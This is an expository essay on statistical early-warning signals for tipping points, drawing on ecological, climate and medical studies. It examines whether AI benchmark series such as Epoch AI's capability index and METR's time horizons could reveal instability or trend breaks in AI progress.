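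Lehnertz (2024), in *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems*, advises researchers to fix these settings beforehand and keep them constant, because if an indicator is tuned separately for each window, its changes may only reflect the tuning. Global Tipping Points (2023), a report on abrupt changes in the climate and other systems, recommends checking that a trend in an indicator holds up under different windows and filters. It also notes that removing the trend from the data changes the autocorrelation, so the absolute value of the autocorrelation usually can't show how far away a tipping point is.

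Better measurements can also produce a false warning. Independent measurement errors add to the variance but not to the covariance between successive measurements, so they lower the measured autocorrelation. Suppose a system has an autocorrelation of 0.6 and the errors vary as much as the system itself. The measured autocorrelation is then 0.30. If a better instrument cuts the variance of the errors to a quarter, the measured autocorrelation rises to 0.48 and the measured variance falls by 38%, although the system has not changed. Global Tipping Points suggests checking whether autocorrelation and variance move in opposite directions in satellite records that combine several sensors. Replacing a noisy AI benchmark with a more precise one could produce the same false warning.

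Filling gaps in a record causes different errors. *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2023) disputes an earlier study that found warning signs in eight indirect records of this circulation (AMOC), which carries warm water north through the Atlantic. Ocean measurements were very sparse before the 1950s, and the variance of the filled-in data rose as more real measurements became available. A test with climate models confirmed this: output with no warning signs showed apparent ones when sampled as sparsely as the historical observations.

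Interpolation can also create autocorrelation. Inserting the midpoint between each pair of neighbours in a series of independent observations raises its autocorrelation from zero to 0.67. If gaps become more common later in a record, interpolating them will therefore produce a rising trend in autocorrelation. Boettiger and Hastings fit statistical models that avoid this problem by accounting for the actual time between observations. That would be an advantage for data on AI models, which companies release at irregular intervals.

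### Records chosen because they tipped

Researchers often test early-warning statistics on historical records that end in an abrupt change. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) explains why this makes the statistics look better than they are. The title refers to a Californian criminal case in which an expert calculated that a randomly chosen person had less than a one-in-12-million chance of matching the description of the culprit. The lower courts convicted a man who matched it. But among millions of people, several may fit the description, so a match does not mean that the chance of innocence is equally small. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968.

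Past abrupt changes may likewise have happened without an approaching bifurcation. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population many thousands of times under constant conditions, so no bifurcation was approaching. In 266 runs, the population still collapsed by chance. They took 500 observations from before each collapse and computed variance and autocorrelation in windows of 250 observations. Both rose more often in these runs than in the simulations as a whole.

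A stable system usually pulls a stray population back, so one that escapes has to do so through a quick series of moves in the same direction. That series looks highly variable and autocorrelated, so the indicators rise if it fills a large part of the last windows. Cutting the record earlier would remove the effect, but nobody knows where to cut without already knowing the stable state, and cutting too early would weaken genuine warnings.

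Although these populations did collapse, Boettiger and Hastings argue that the warnings were still false alarms. At the time of the forecast, each population was more likely to recover than to collapse, and others that strayed just as far did recover. Their model-based method gave no false alarms in the 266 runs, though they caution that it may still be capable of them. Experiments with many copies of a system avoid the problem because researchers can count the copies that did not tip.

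Even without this bias, the value of a warning depends on how common approaching transitions are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 monitored systems are approaching one. On the simulated population, the model comparison detected 61% of transitions with 5% false alarms. At those rates, it would raise about 31 correct warnings and 48 false ones, so 39% of its warnings would be right. For variance, which detected 25% at the same false-alarm rate, the figure would be 21%. Testing either method only on AI benchmarks where scores had jumped would not reveal these false alarms.

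### Tests on lakes, brains and beehives

O'Brien and colleagues avoided this kind of selection by including records with no transition. They used plankton data from nine lakes and first identified the abrupt shifts that were likely bifurcations. They counted a shift only if the plankton jumped both over time and in response to a small change in temperature and nutrients, and showed signs of two alternative states. Of the 18 plankton groups, two from each lake, only 4 met these conditions. The final data set had 44 series that led up to such a transition and 242 that did not, and the records were 9 to 30 years long.

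Rolling windows, the standard method, did no better than chance on monthly data and correctly classified only about 29% of yearly series. The best results came from combining several plankton series and using an expanding window, which keeps all past data as new observations are added. This method was right in about 59% of cases with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included 50%. A machine-learning model called EWSNet detected 92% of approaching transitions in monthly data but correctly classified only 20% of the series without one, so it raised an alarm for most series whether or not a transition was approaching.

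These results count more against using the theory routinely than against the theory itself. O'Brien and colleagues call their classification of the lakes a best guess, and they tested many individual plankton types that may not have slowed down even if the lake as a whole was losing stability. But a lake manager would face the same problem, because knowing which type to watch requires a model of the ecosystem.

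Early-warning statistics also failed to give warning of human epileptic seizures, and short records cannot explain that failure. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, analysed 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 28 patients. The recordings had 200 readings a second and covered 105 seizures. The researchers compared variance and autocorrelation in the four hours before each seizure with the rest of the recording. They also shuffled the intervals between seizures 19 times to create 19 sets of false seizure times. A recording site passed only if its indicators distinguished the real pre-seizure periods better than they distinguished the false ones in every set.

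About a seventh of the 1,647 sites passed, but at most of them the indicators pointed to faster recovery before a seizure, the opposite of critical slowing down. After further checks, Wilkat and colleagues still found slowing in two or three patients, at 1% to 2% of their sites. Much of the variation in the indicators followed daily rhythms such as sleep. Wilkat and colleagues suggest that seizures may not be caused by bifurcations, in which case denser data would not help. The recordings were dense, but each patient had only about four seizures on average, so the study could still have missed a pattern specific to one person.

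The bee researchers had both collapsing and surviving colonies under similar conditions. Five hives in northern Italy suffered a heavy mite infestation and collapsed, while five others received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. Proverbio and colleagues measured how well the trend in each statistic distinguished the two groups, using the AUC, where 0.5 means guessing:

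| Statistic | AUC, daily averages | AUC, readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy ones. The simplest measure, a falling mean, did best. But with only five hives in each group, a score from guessing would typically fall about 0.19 above or below 0.5, so none of these values is clearly different from chance. Temperature was also a poor stand-in for the number of bees, because it sometimes stayed stable while a colony shrank.

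Early-warning statistics have had some successes in the field besides the lake experiment with a control. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes lake sediments that recorded swings between clear and murky water for years before the lake turned murky for good. The swings raised the variance and skewness. This is encouraging, but the lake was jumping between two states, not recovering more and more slowly within one. The record also ends in a known transition, so it can't show by itself how often such swings occur without a lasting change afterward.

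### Dating the collapse of an ocean current

Predicting when a system will tip is harder still. Suppose that α² falls steadily and has halved between two estimates made 50 years apart, so the bifurcation is another 50 years away. If the first estimate of α is 10% too low and the second 10% too high, the forecast becomes about 150 years. With the errors reversed, it becomes 25 years. With errors of 20%, the forecast ranges from 14 years to never.

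*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023) nevertheless estimates when the AMOC will tip. It extrapolates the loss of stability in an indirect record of the current and arrives at 2057, with a 95% range of 2037 to 2109 if the model is approximately correct.

Its estimates imply a relaxation time of about four months at the start of the decline and a forcing time of 133 years, a ratio of about 400. That is high enough for a single estimate with 20% error. But Clarke and colleagues list the AMOC's time scale as 15 to 300 years, which would reduce the ratio to 9 at best. The record may therefore consist mostly of data about months-long fluctuations, with almost none about the slow circulation that is supposed to tip. The 95% range doesn't include that uncertainty.

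Ben Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, argue that predicted tipping dates are unreliable even if the AMOC has a tipping point and is approaching it. They examined how the results depend on data processing, including how researchers fill gaps and how the number of observations grows. They conclude that nobody can estimate the date by extrapolating from historical data.

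This doesn't rule out a loss of stability. Three of the same researchers co-wrote Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point*, whose title states the conclusion. Others doubt that stability is being lost. *A new indicator for the AMOC strength still gives no indication* (2024) argues against using windows of several decades in short series that probably contain structural breaks, and finds no sign of an imminent collapse with methods it presents as more suitable.

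Rahmstorf and Caesar (2026), in *The balance of evidence indicates a slowing AMOC*, note that continuous direct measurements cover only two decades, which is too short to separate climate change from natural variability. They combine several kinds of evidence and conclude that the current has weakened. This conclusion concerns the current's strength, not its stability, and did not require estimating a return rate.

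Lohmann adds that climate scientists, unlike earthquake or market forecasters, have no earlier human-caused tipping events to test their methods on. He argues that forecasting such an event first requires a very strong theoretical basis. AI forecasters would also have no earlier events to test their methods on, and they would have less theory to rely on.

### Getting more out of short records

One remedy is to observe many places at once instead of one place for a long time. Clarke and colleagues simulated a ring of linked locations and computed the variance across them at each moment, so they needed no rolling window. When the links were weak, this spatial variance still had some skill under forcing about ten times as fast as the fastest at which the usual indicators worked. It also gave fewer false alarms when the system was moving away from the bifurcation. When the links were so strong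 that the whole ring fluctuated together, these advantages disappeared because the locations no longer gave separate information.

The method may therefore suit forests better than ocean currents. For AI, the separate locations might be companies or deployed services, but these often share models, chips and research methods, so a disturbance could easily affect many of them at once.

In systems with a regular cycle, the timing of events can also give warning. Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems*, simulated a system that jumps between two states in every cycle of its forcing, until the forcing becomes too weak and the jumps stop. Before the jumps stopped, they came later in the cycle and their timing became more variable. These changes gave better warning than variance or autocorrelation. The approach requires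 many repeated jumps, so it would not help with a transition that happens only once.

Researchers can also measure the disturbances. Global Tipping Points suggests computing the same statistics for the rainfall over a forest as for the forest, to see whether a rise in the forest's statistics comes from the weather. This would help when disturbances become stronger or slower, which can raise the usual indicators even if the system isn't losing stability.

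How reliable a warning must be depends on what people would do with it. Boettiger and Hastings object to the usual 5% limit on false alarms because it implies that a false alarm is worse than a missed transition, which makes little sense if the transition would be a catastrophe. In the example of 1,000 monitored systems, 39% of the warnings from the model comparison were correct. Acting on them would be worthwhile on average if the action reliably prevented the transition and cost less than 39% of the damage the transition would cause.

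The warning must also leave enough time to act. Du Plessis and colleagues define the lead time as the interval between the prediction and the start of tipping, and point out that making decisions uses up part of it. An action meant to prevent tipping has to take effect while the system can still return. They also conclude that in the ideal case, where an action brings only benefits, people should take it without waiting for a warning.

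## What benchmark records of AI progress can show

Epoch AI built the ECI, and METR built the time horizon, to show how fast AI improves. For that purpose, the scatter of individual models around the trend is noise that partly averages out. Early-warning statistics discard the trend and use only the scatter, so anything that changes the scatter, such as a new set of tasks or a different scale, can look like a change in stability.

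### How Epoch AI and METR score a model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and assume that the model's score on the benchmark is

1/(1 + exp(−s(C − D))).

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. In the paper's units, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. On an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the formula gives scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 4, it gives about 1% and 50%.

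A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Because the benchmarks have models in common, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results per model and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

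METR starts from individual tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 29% of the 228 tasks had no usable human time, so METR relied on an expert's estimate. Each AI model attempts every task several times and either passes or fails. METR (2026) assumes that the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t is

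1/(1 + (t/h)^k),

where h is the 50% time horizon and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and k at 0.6, the model should complete 82% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks.

To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly draws random samples of its task families, tasks and attempts, and refits the curve each time. The resulting confidence intervals often extend a factor of 2 in both directions. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

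| | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| What one score rests on | At least 4 benchmarks | About 230 tasks, usually with 6 to 8 attempts each |
| Models covered | 179 in the 2025 paper | 26 up to May 2026 |
| Frontier observations | 11 records between January 2025 and mid-August 2026 | At most 26, and fewer if only records count |
| Uncertainty | Error bars that show how far a score can move before the fit worsens by 5% | 95% confidence intervals, often a factor of 2 each way |

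The ECI's error bars are not confidence intervals, so they can't be compared directly with METR's. The time-horizon series also has gaps. In the summer of 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a published horizon. METR explained that it has limited capacity and doesn't promise to cover every model.

### A series that cannot fall

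Both organisations usually draw the frontier only from models that beat every earlier release. Such a series can never fall, so it doesn't record setbacks. GPT-4.5, for example, came out after o1 but isn't in the series, because Ho and colleagues estimate its capability at 2.09, below o1's 2.28. If every new model for six months failed to beat the record, the series would stay flat, just as it would if nobody had released anything.

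An unusually good model causes a different error. Suppose the trend rises by 14 ECI points a year and one model scores 7 points above it. If later models score on the trend, none of them sets a new record for six months. Over that time, the record's lead over the trend shrinks from 7 points to 0, which looks like a slow recovery. But the six months is just the 7-point lead divided by the trend's rise of 14 points a year, so it can't be used to estimate the return rate.

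Taking the best score so far also creates autocorrelation, even when the models' scores are independent. If 100 models of equal ability differed only by luck, about five would set a record. The best score would stay the same between records, so most neighbouring values would be identical.

Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways to test whether capabilities had accelerated. One version includes all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. This series is an improvement because it can fall, unlike a series of records, but many of its ups and downs only reflect which company released a model last.

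Suppose two developers improve equally fast and one is always 4 points ahead. If they take turns releasing models, the deviations from their common trend alternate between +2 and −2, and the lag-1 autocorrelation is close to −1. If each developer then starts releasing two models in a row, the autocorrelation rises to about 0, although neither developer's progress has become less stable. A researcher could avoid this by analysing each developer separately, but OpenAI's numbered versions from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra provide only about eight observations in 13 months.

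### Filling the days between releases

Two of Epoch AI's four data sets contain a value for every day. One repeats the best score until the next record, and the other interpolates linearly between records. The interpolation is useful for fitting trends because it keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

Either method would ruin an estimate of the return rate. Suppose records come 48 days apart, the recent median, and their deviations from the trend are independent. If a researcher carries each value forward, 47 of every 48 daily values equal the one before, so the autocorrelation is 0.98. The standard formula turns this into a relaxation time of about 48 days, which is the gap between records. If the researcher joins the records with straight lines instead, the autocorrelation is 0.9993 and the apparent relaxation time is about four years.

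A change in the release schedule could then look like critical slowing down. If the gap between records grew from 16 to 61 days, the shortest and longest gaps in the recent series, the autocorrelation of the carried-forward values would rise from 0.94 to 0.98. Straight lines between records also can't be drawn until the next record arrives, so they would be no use for real-time warning.

### Chance variation depends on the score

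On a test of n questions, the number of correct answers varies by chance, with a variance of np(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. With 100 questions, the variance is 9 when p is 10%, 25 when p is 50%, and 9 when p is 90%.

As successive models improved from 10% to 50%, the variance would therefore rise 2.8-fold. In the saddle-node model, such a rise would mean the system had covered 87% of the distance to the bifurcation, but on the test it means only that the models have reached the middle of the scale. Checking the autocorrelation as well helps somewhat to avoid this misreading, because independent sampling errors do not raise it.

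A researcher could subtract the variance expected from chance, but that variance depends on whether each test reuses the same tasks or draws new ones. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 has a 50% chance of success on each mixed task, its number of successes would have a variance of about 8 when it is rerun on the same 100 tasks. The variance would be 25 if the researcher chose 100 new tasks of this kind each time.

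Successive models face the same tasks, so tasks that happen to suit them can raise all their scores. Part of the sampling error then persists from one release to the next. Repeated attempts by one model are not independent either, because the model may be unusually good or bad at a particular task. Nguyen and Fithian include this correlation in their statistical model. METR tried a version with a correlation of 0.1, in which eight attempts at a task provide about as much information as 4.7 independent ones.

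Repeated attempts can also reveal unreliability that a single attempt would miss, so a consistency test can register changes that would barely show on a nearly saturated benchmark. If a model gets each try right 97% of the time, independently of the others, it will be right five times in a row 86% of the time. If its success rate per try slips to 95%, the rate for five in a row falls to 77%. This rate would be useful to monitor, but a researcher would have to keep the scoring rule fixed, because switching to the stricter rule would alone raise the sampling variance fourfold. On 100 questions, that variance is about 3 squared percentage points at a score of 97% and 12 at 86%.

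### Percentages, logits and hours

The size of a fluctuation depends on the scale as well. Statisticians often convert a score p into a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the two ends of the percentage scale. The ECI's formula does the same. In the table, the two middle columns describe the same chance variation on a 100-question test. The last column shows what happens in percentages if models scatter around their trend by a constant 0.2 logits:

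| Score | Sampling variance, squared percentage points | Sampling variance, squared logits | Variance from a constant scatter of 0.2 logits, squared percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.11 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 25 | 0.04 | 25 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.11 | 3.2 |
| 97% | 2.9 | 0.34 | 0.3 |

As a benchmark score rises from 50% to 97%, its sampling variance falls to about an eighth of its initial value when scores are expressed as percentages, but rises more than eightfold when they are converted to logits. Two researchers using different scales for the same data could therefore reach opposite conclusions, one that the system was becoming more stable and the other that it was about to tip.

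Measuring time horizons in hours is even more misleading. If models' horizons typically fall within 20% of the trend, their scatter in hours grows in proportion to the horizon. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on METR's original plot as four months. At that pace, the horizon grows 8-fold in a year and the variance in hours grows 64-fold, while the variance of the horizon's logarithm stays the same.

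The logarithm of human time is also an imperfect scale. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to this logarithm. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises almost in proportion to the logarithm elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

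In the flat range, a small difference in ability changes the time horizon a lot. If difficulty rose only a quarter as fast there as elsewhere, the same scatter in ability would produce 16 times the variance in log time. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes, which is in the flat range. A researcher who followed the record from there to horizons of several hours might see the variance fall sharply and wrongly infer that AI progress had become more stable.

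Some critics go further and argue that capability has no good y-axis. Test results can rank models, but any scale that preserves the ranking agrees with it equally well, so the distances between models depend on the curve the researcher assumes. Epoch AI treats the ECI as linear, so a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that property comes from the assumed logistic curve. Treating hours as the true scale has the odd consequence that the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, from 4.9 to 12 hours, would be a larger advance than all earlier progress combined.

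Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with the logarithm of METR's time horizons and found a close linear relationship, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). This is some evidence that the distances between capability estimates are meaningful, but both measures assume logistic curves, which could explain part of the agreement.

Nguyen and Fithian offer a more constructive reply. They keep human time as an external measure but estimate how it relates to difficulty, and they recommend interpreting time horizons alongside a plot of that relationship. Their method also predicted held-out results better than a standard logistic fit. Its difficulty scale still depends on an assumed curve, so the method doesn't fully answer the critics.

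The objection matters less for early-warning statistics than for claims about exponential growth. Any smooth change of scale is almost linear over a small range, so it multiplies all the deviations by nearly the same number. This changes the variance but hardly affects the autocorrelation or the return rate that researchers estimate from it.

The time horizons of frontier models don't stay within a small range. If the time horizon grows eightfold within one window, a straight trend line that fits its logarithm well will fit its value in hours badly, and the poor fit raises the autocorrelation just as an unnoticed change of speed does. Researchers would need to try several plausible scales and distrust any warning that appears on only one.

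### Saturation and new tasks

As models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, they become harder to tell apart. Epoch AI notes that a really good model and an extremely good one can both score 100%. The ECI deals with this by adding harder benchmarks, and METR does so by adding longer tasks.

METR's estimates became much less precise before it could extend its task suite far enough. On a logarithmic scale, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is almost twice as wide as that for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out only two and a half months earlier. This implies about 3.5 times the error variance. The real scatter between models may have grown less, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which the models share. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

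Near the edge of the suite, the results also depend heavily on the analysis. METR examined how different choices affected the 50% time horizon in March 2026:

| Change in the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake in the fitting method | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Using other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, generally within 10% for others |
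| Capping human times at 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
| Correcting for errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for frontier models, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |

With this curve, a model's time horizon can even fall when its performance improves. METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks make the curve slope gently, so it doesn't drop to a 50% success rate until the tasks are much longer. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper and reaches 50% at shorter tasks.

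These problems affect the trend less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, though a systematic error as large as the differences between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplied every horizon by the same factor would not affect early-warning statistics either, because removing the trend would remove it too. But most of the effects in METR's table are larger for the newest models, so they would change the deviations from the trend just where a researcher was looking for a warning.

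The measuring instrument changed again in January 2026, when METR increased the number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, according to Metavert. METR (2026) re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models measured with the old suite. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals are wide enough to hide a considerable change in scatter.

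The next revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the revision includes more open-ended tasks and much longer ones. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding. For instance, when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

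If METR continues to extend its suite in stages, measurement error will probably grow as models approach the limit of each version and shrink when the next is released. Variance would then rise and fall with the error. Each new version, being more precise, would also raise the measured autocorrelation, which could be mistaken for an early-warning signal just after the update.

The ECI changes more gradually. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so new results can shift the scores of old models even if nobody has tested them again. Ho and colleagues think they have somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. As better models arrive, these difficulty estimates may change, along with the capability estimates that depend on them. To test whether the index could have given a warning, a researcher would need the version that existed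 at the time.

### A signal hidden by unrelated variation

Even a perfectly measured score could conceal a loss of stability if most of its variation came from something else. In the formula that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen derive for a mixed measurement, the variance is

σ_X²/(4√|λ|) + c,

where σ_X is the strength of the noise in the critical variable, as it appears in the measurement, and c is the constant variance of everything unrelated to the bifurcation. The table follows a system from λ = −0.5 to λ = −0.05, where it has covered 90% of the distance, with σ_X² = 1:

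| | No unrelated variation (c = 0) | Unrelated variation of 5 (c = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance at λ = −0.5 | 0.35 | 5.35 |
| Variance at λ = −0.05 | 1.12 | 6.12 |
| Rise in variance | 3.2-fold | 14% |
| Independent observations needed per window for the rise to equal two standard errors | About 12 | About 900 |
| Share of the distance covered when the variance has risen by 50% | 56% | 99% |

Someone who overlooked the unrelated variation would also overestimate the remaining distance. In the simple saddle-node model, the distance is inversely proportional to the square of the variance. They would therefore infer from a 14% rise in variance that 77% of the original distance remained, when the true figure was 10%.

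Nobody knows how large c is for AI benchmarks, but a single capability score leaves much of the variation unexplained. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, Ho and colleagues' estimates explained 71% of the variation on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that involved images. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that companies optimise their models for different things.

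*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives a more recent example. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the ECI, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models Hong tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Averaging many benchmarks reduces random noise, but it can hide a signal that appears in only one of them. Suppose an index averages 20 benchmarks that fluctuate independently and by equal amounts. If the variance of one benchmark quadruples, the variance of the index rises by only 15%. A broad index would be the right choice if a range of abilities lost stability together. For a narrow ability, such as evading oversight, a dedicated test would be much more sensitive, provided researchers knew in advance which ability to watch.

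### What better tests could repair

Many of these problems can be reduced in practice. Adding more long tasks would narrow the confidence intervals at the frontier, and giving partial credit would produce useful scores before a model could complete a whole task. Evaluators could test the same group of models on both old and new suites to show how much of a change in scatter came from the tasks. They could also publish results for every major release, including those from repeated attempts, so that researchers could estimate the sampling variance and subtract it.

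This would take considerable work. METR makes six attempts per task, or about 1,000 runs per model, and the process usually takes at least one or two weeks. Older models may also become unavailable before anyone can run them on a new suite, so evaluators would need lasting access to a few reference models.

However, better tests would not make the frontier series longer. Retesting a released model measures the noise in the test more accurately, but it adds no observation of how AI capability recovers from a disturbance. Even if METR had measured all 26 models perfectly and at regular intervals, an autocorrelation of 0.5 would still have a standard error of 0.17. A more precise score also would not establish that capability has a stable path to return to.

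## Changes of slope found in short AI series

AI series are too short to estimate the return rate reliably, but researchers have used them for the simpler task of testing whether progress has sped up. They look for a trend break, a date at which the fitted slope of a series changes. Epoch AI and METR have found breaks in capability indices, time horizons and pretraining loss.

A test for a trend break needs observations from after the change, so it does not give an early warning. It also uses the trend, which early-warning statistics remove. Nor is a change of slope a reliable sign of lost stability, since a system can speed up while remaining stable or lose stability with no change in its trend. A trend break could serve as a warning mainly in rate-induced tipping, where a system tips because the forcing changes too fast, and only if researchers noticed the break in time to slow the forcing.

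### Fitting two lines instead of one

The simplest model with a trend break is

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − t₀),

where y is the score, t is time and t₀ is the date of the break. The slope is b before the break and b + c after it, and the two lines meet at t₀. For each possible date, a computer finds the values of a, b and c that minimise the sum of the squared deviations. It then keeps the date with the smallest sum. Some researchers also allow a jump at the break, so that the lines need not meet.

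If a researcher chooses the date in advance, c exceeds two standard errors by chance in about 5% of series with no break. If a computer instead tries many dates across the middle 70% of the record and keeps the one that most favours a break, the false-alarm rate rises to between 15% and 20% in a long series with independent noise. Bringing the rate back to 5% requires a threshold of about 2.5 standard errors, or more if the model also allows a jump.

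Break dates near the end of the record are especially unreliable. If the break falls between the last two observations, the second line can pass exactly through the last observation, whatever its value.

These figures also assume that the deviations are independent. If neighbouring deviations have an autocorrelation of 0.5, the true standard error in a long series is about 1.7 times as large as the usual formula implies, so a change of slope that appears to be 2.5 standard errors is really about 1.4. A researcher can allow for both problems by running the same search on artificial series that have a straight trend and the same dates, scatter and autocorrelation as the real record. The standard procedure for early-warning statistics also uses artificial series in this way.

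### How long detection takes

Suppose that the best score on the ECI rises by 6 points a year, then by 14, and that new records come 48 days apart. Each record after the break lies on average 1.05 points farther above the old trend than the one before. The table shows how long it takes for the change in slope to reach 2.5 standard errors, if researchers already know the old trend exactly:

| Typical scatter around the trend | Time until detection is as likely as not | Time until detection is 80% likely |
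|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3 records, 5 months | 3 records, 5 months |
| 2 points | 4 records, 6 months | 5 records, 8 months |
| 4 points | 6 records, 9 months | 8 records, 13 months |

The lower rows are probably more realistic. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an error bar from 151.5 to 158.4. Researchers also have to estimate the old trend, which takes more data.

The delay in detecting a change of slope is roughly proportional to the cube root of the interval between observations, so releasing models twice as often shortens it by only about 21%. Elapsed time matters more, because the gap between the old and new trends grows with time.

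METR's measurements show a similar delay. According to the online essay *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report estimated that time horizons doubled every 7 months. The report added that the doubling time might have fallen to 3 to 5 months in 2024, but only six data points supported this. METR's later update found a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, so time horizons grow about tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold.

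### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI made the most systematic comparison in April 2026, fitting eight curves to each of four measures of capability. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models get five attempts to submit working code. The curves included a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, a line with one break, and several smooth curves that steepen over time. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

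Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the first few observations, using at least four or five, and measured the prediction error over the next six months. It then added one observation and repeated the process. This method, called expanding-window validation, penalises curves that fit chance variation in the earlier data.

It can also separate curves that fit the past record almost equally well. Suppose that the ECI rises by 6 points a year for 18 months and then by 14 points a year for the next 18. The best-fitting quadratic curve stays within about 1.1 points of this record, a gap that may be smaller than the scatter between models. If both curves are extended past the end of the record, however, they are about 3 points apart after six months and nearly 7 after a year.

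Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so it is unclear from the data whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating.

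On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that progress on it may not have accelerated because it gives models no outside tools and few attempts, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. WeirdML V2 also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a break. The three measures on which progress accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and so use them for reinforcement learning. Progress in other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

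The comparison does not show that anyone could have forecast the acceleration. Before September 2024, forecasters had no reasoning models to fit a separate line to, and Epoch AI included that line after the success of reasoning models was known.

The date of the break is also uncertain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, five months after the change in the ECI trend.

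A jump could explain the early date. Suppose that reasoning models raised the ECI by 3.3 points at once in September 2024 and also raised its slope from 6 to 14 points a year. The new line, extended backwards, meets the old one 3.3/8 = 0.41 years earlier, in April. A trend model that doesn't allow a jump can therefore place the break months before its cause.

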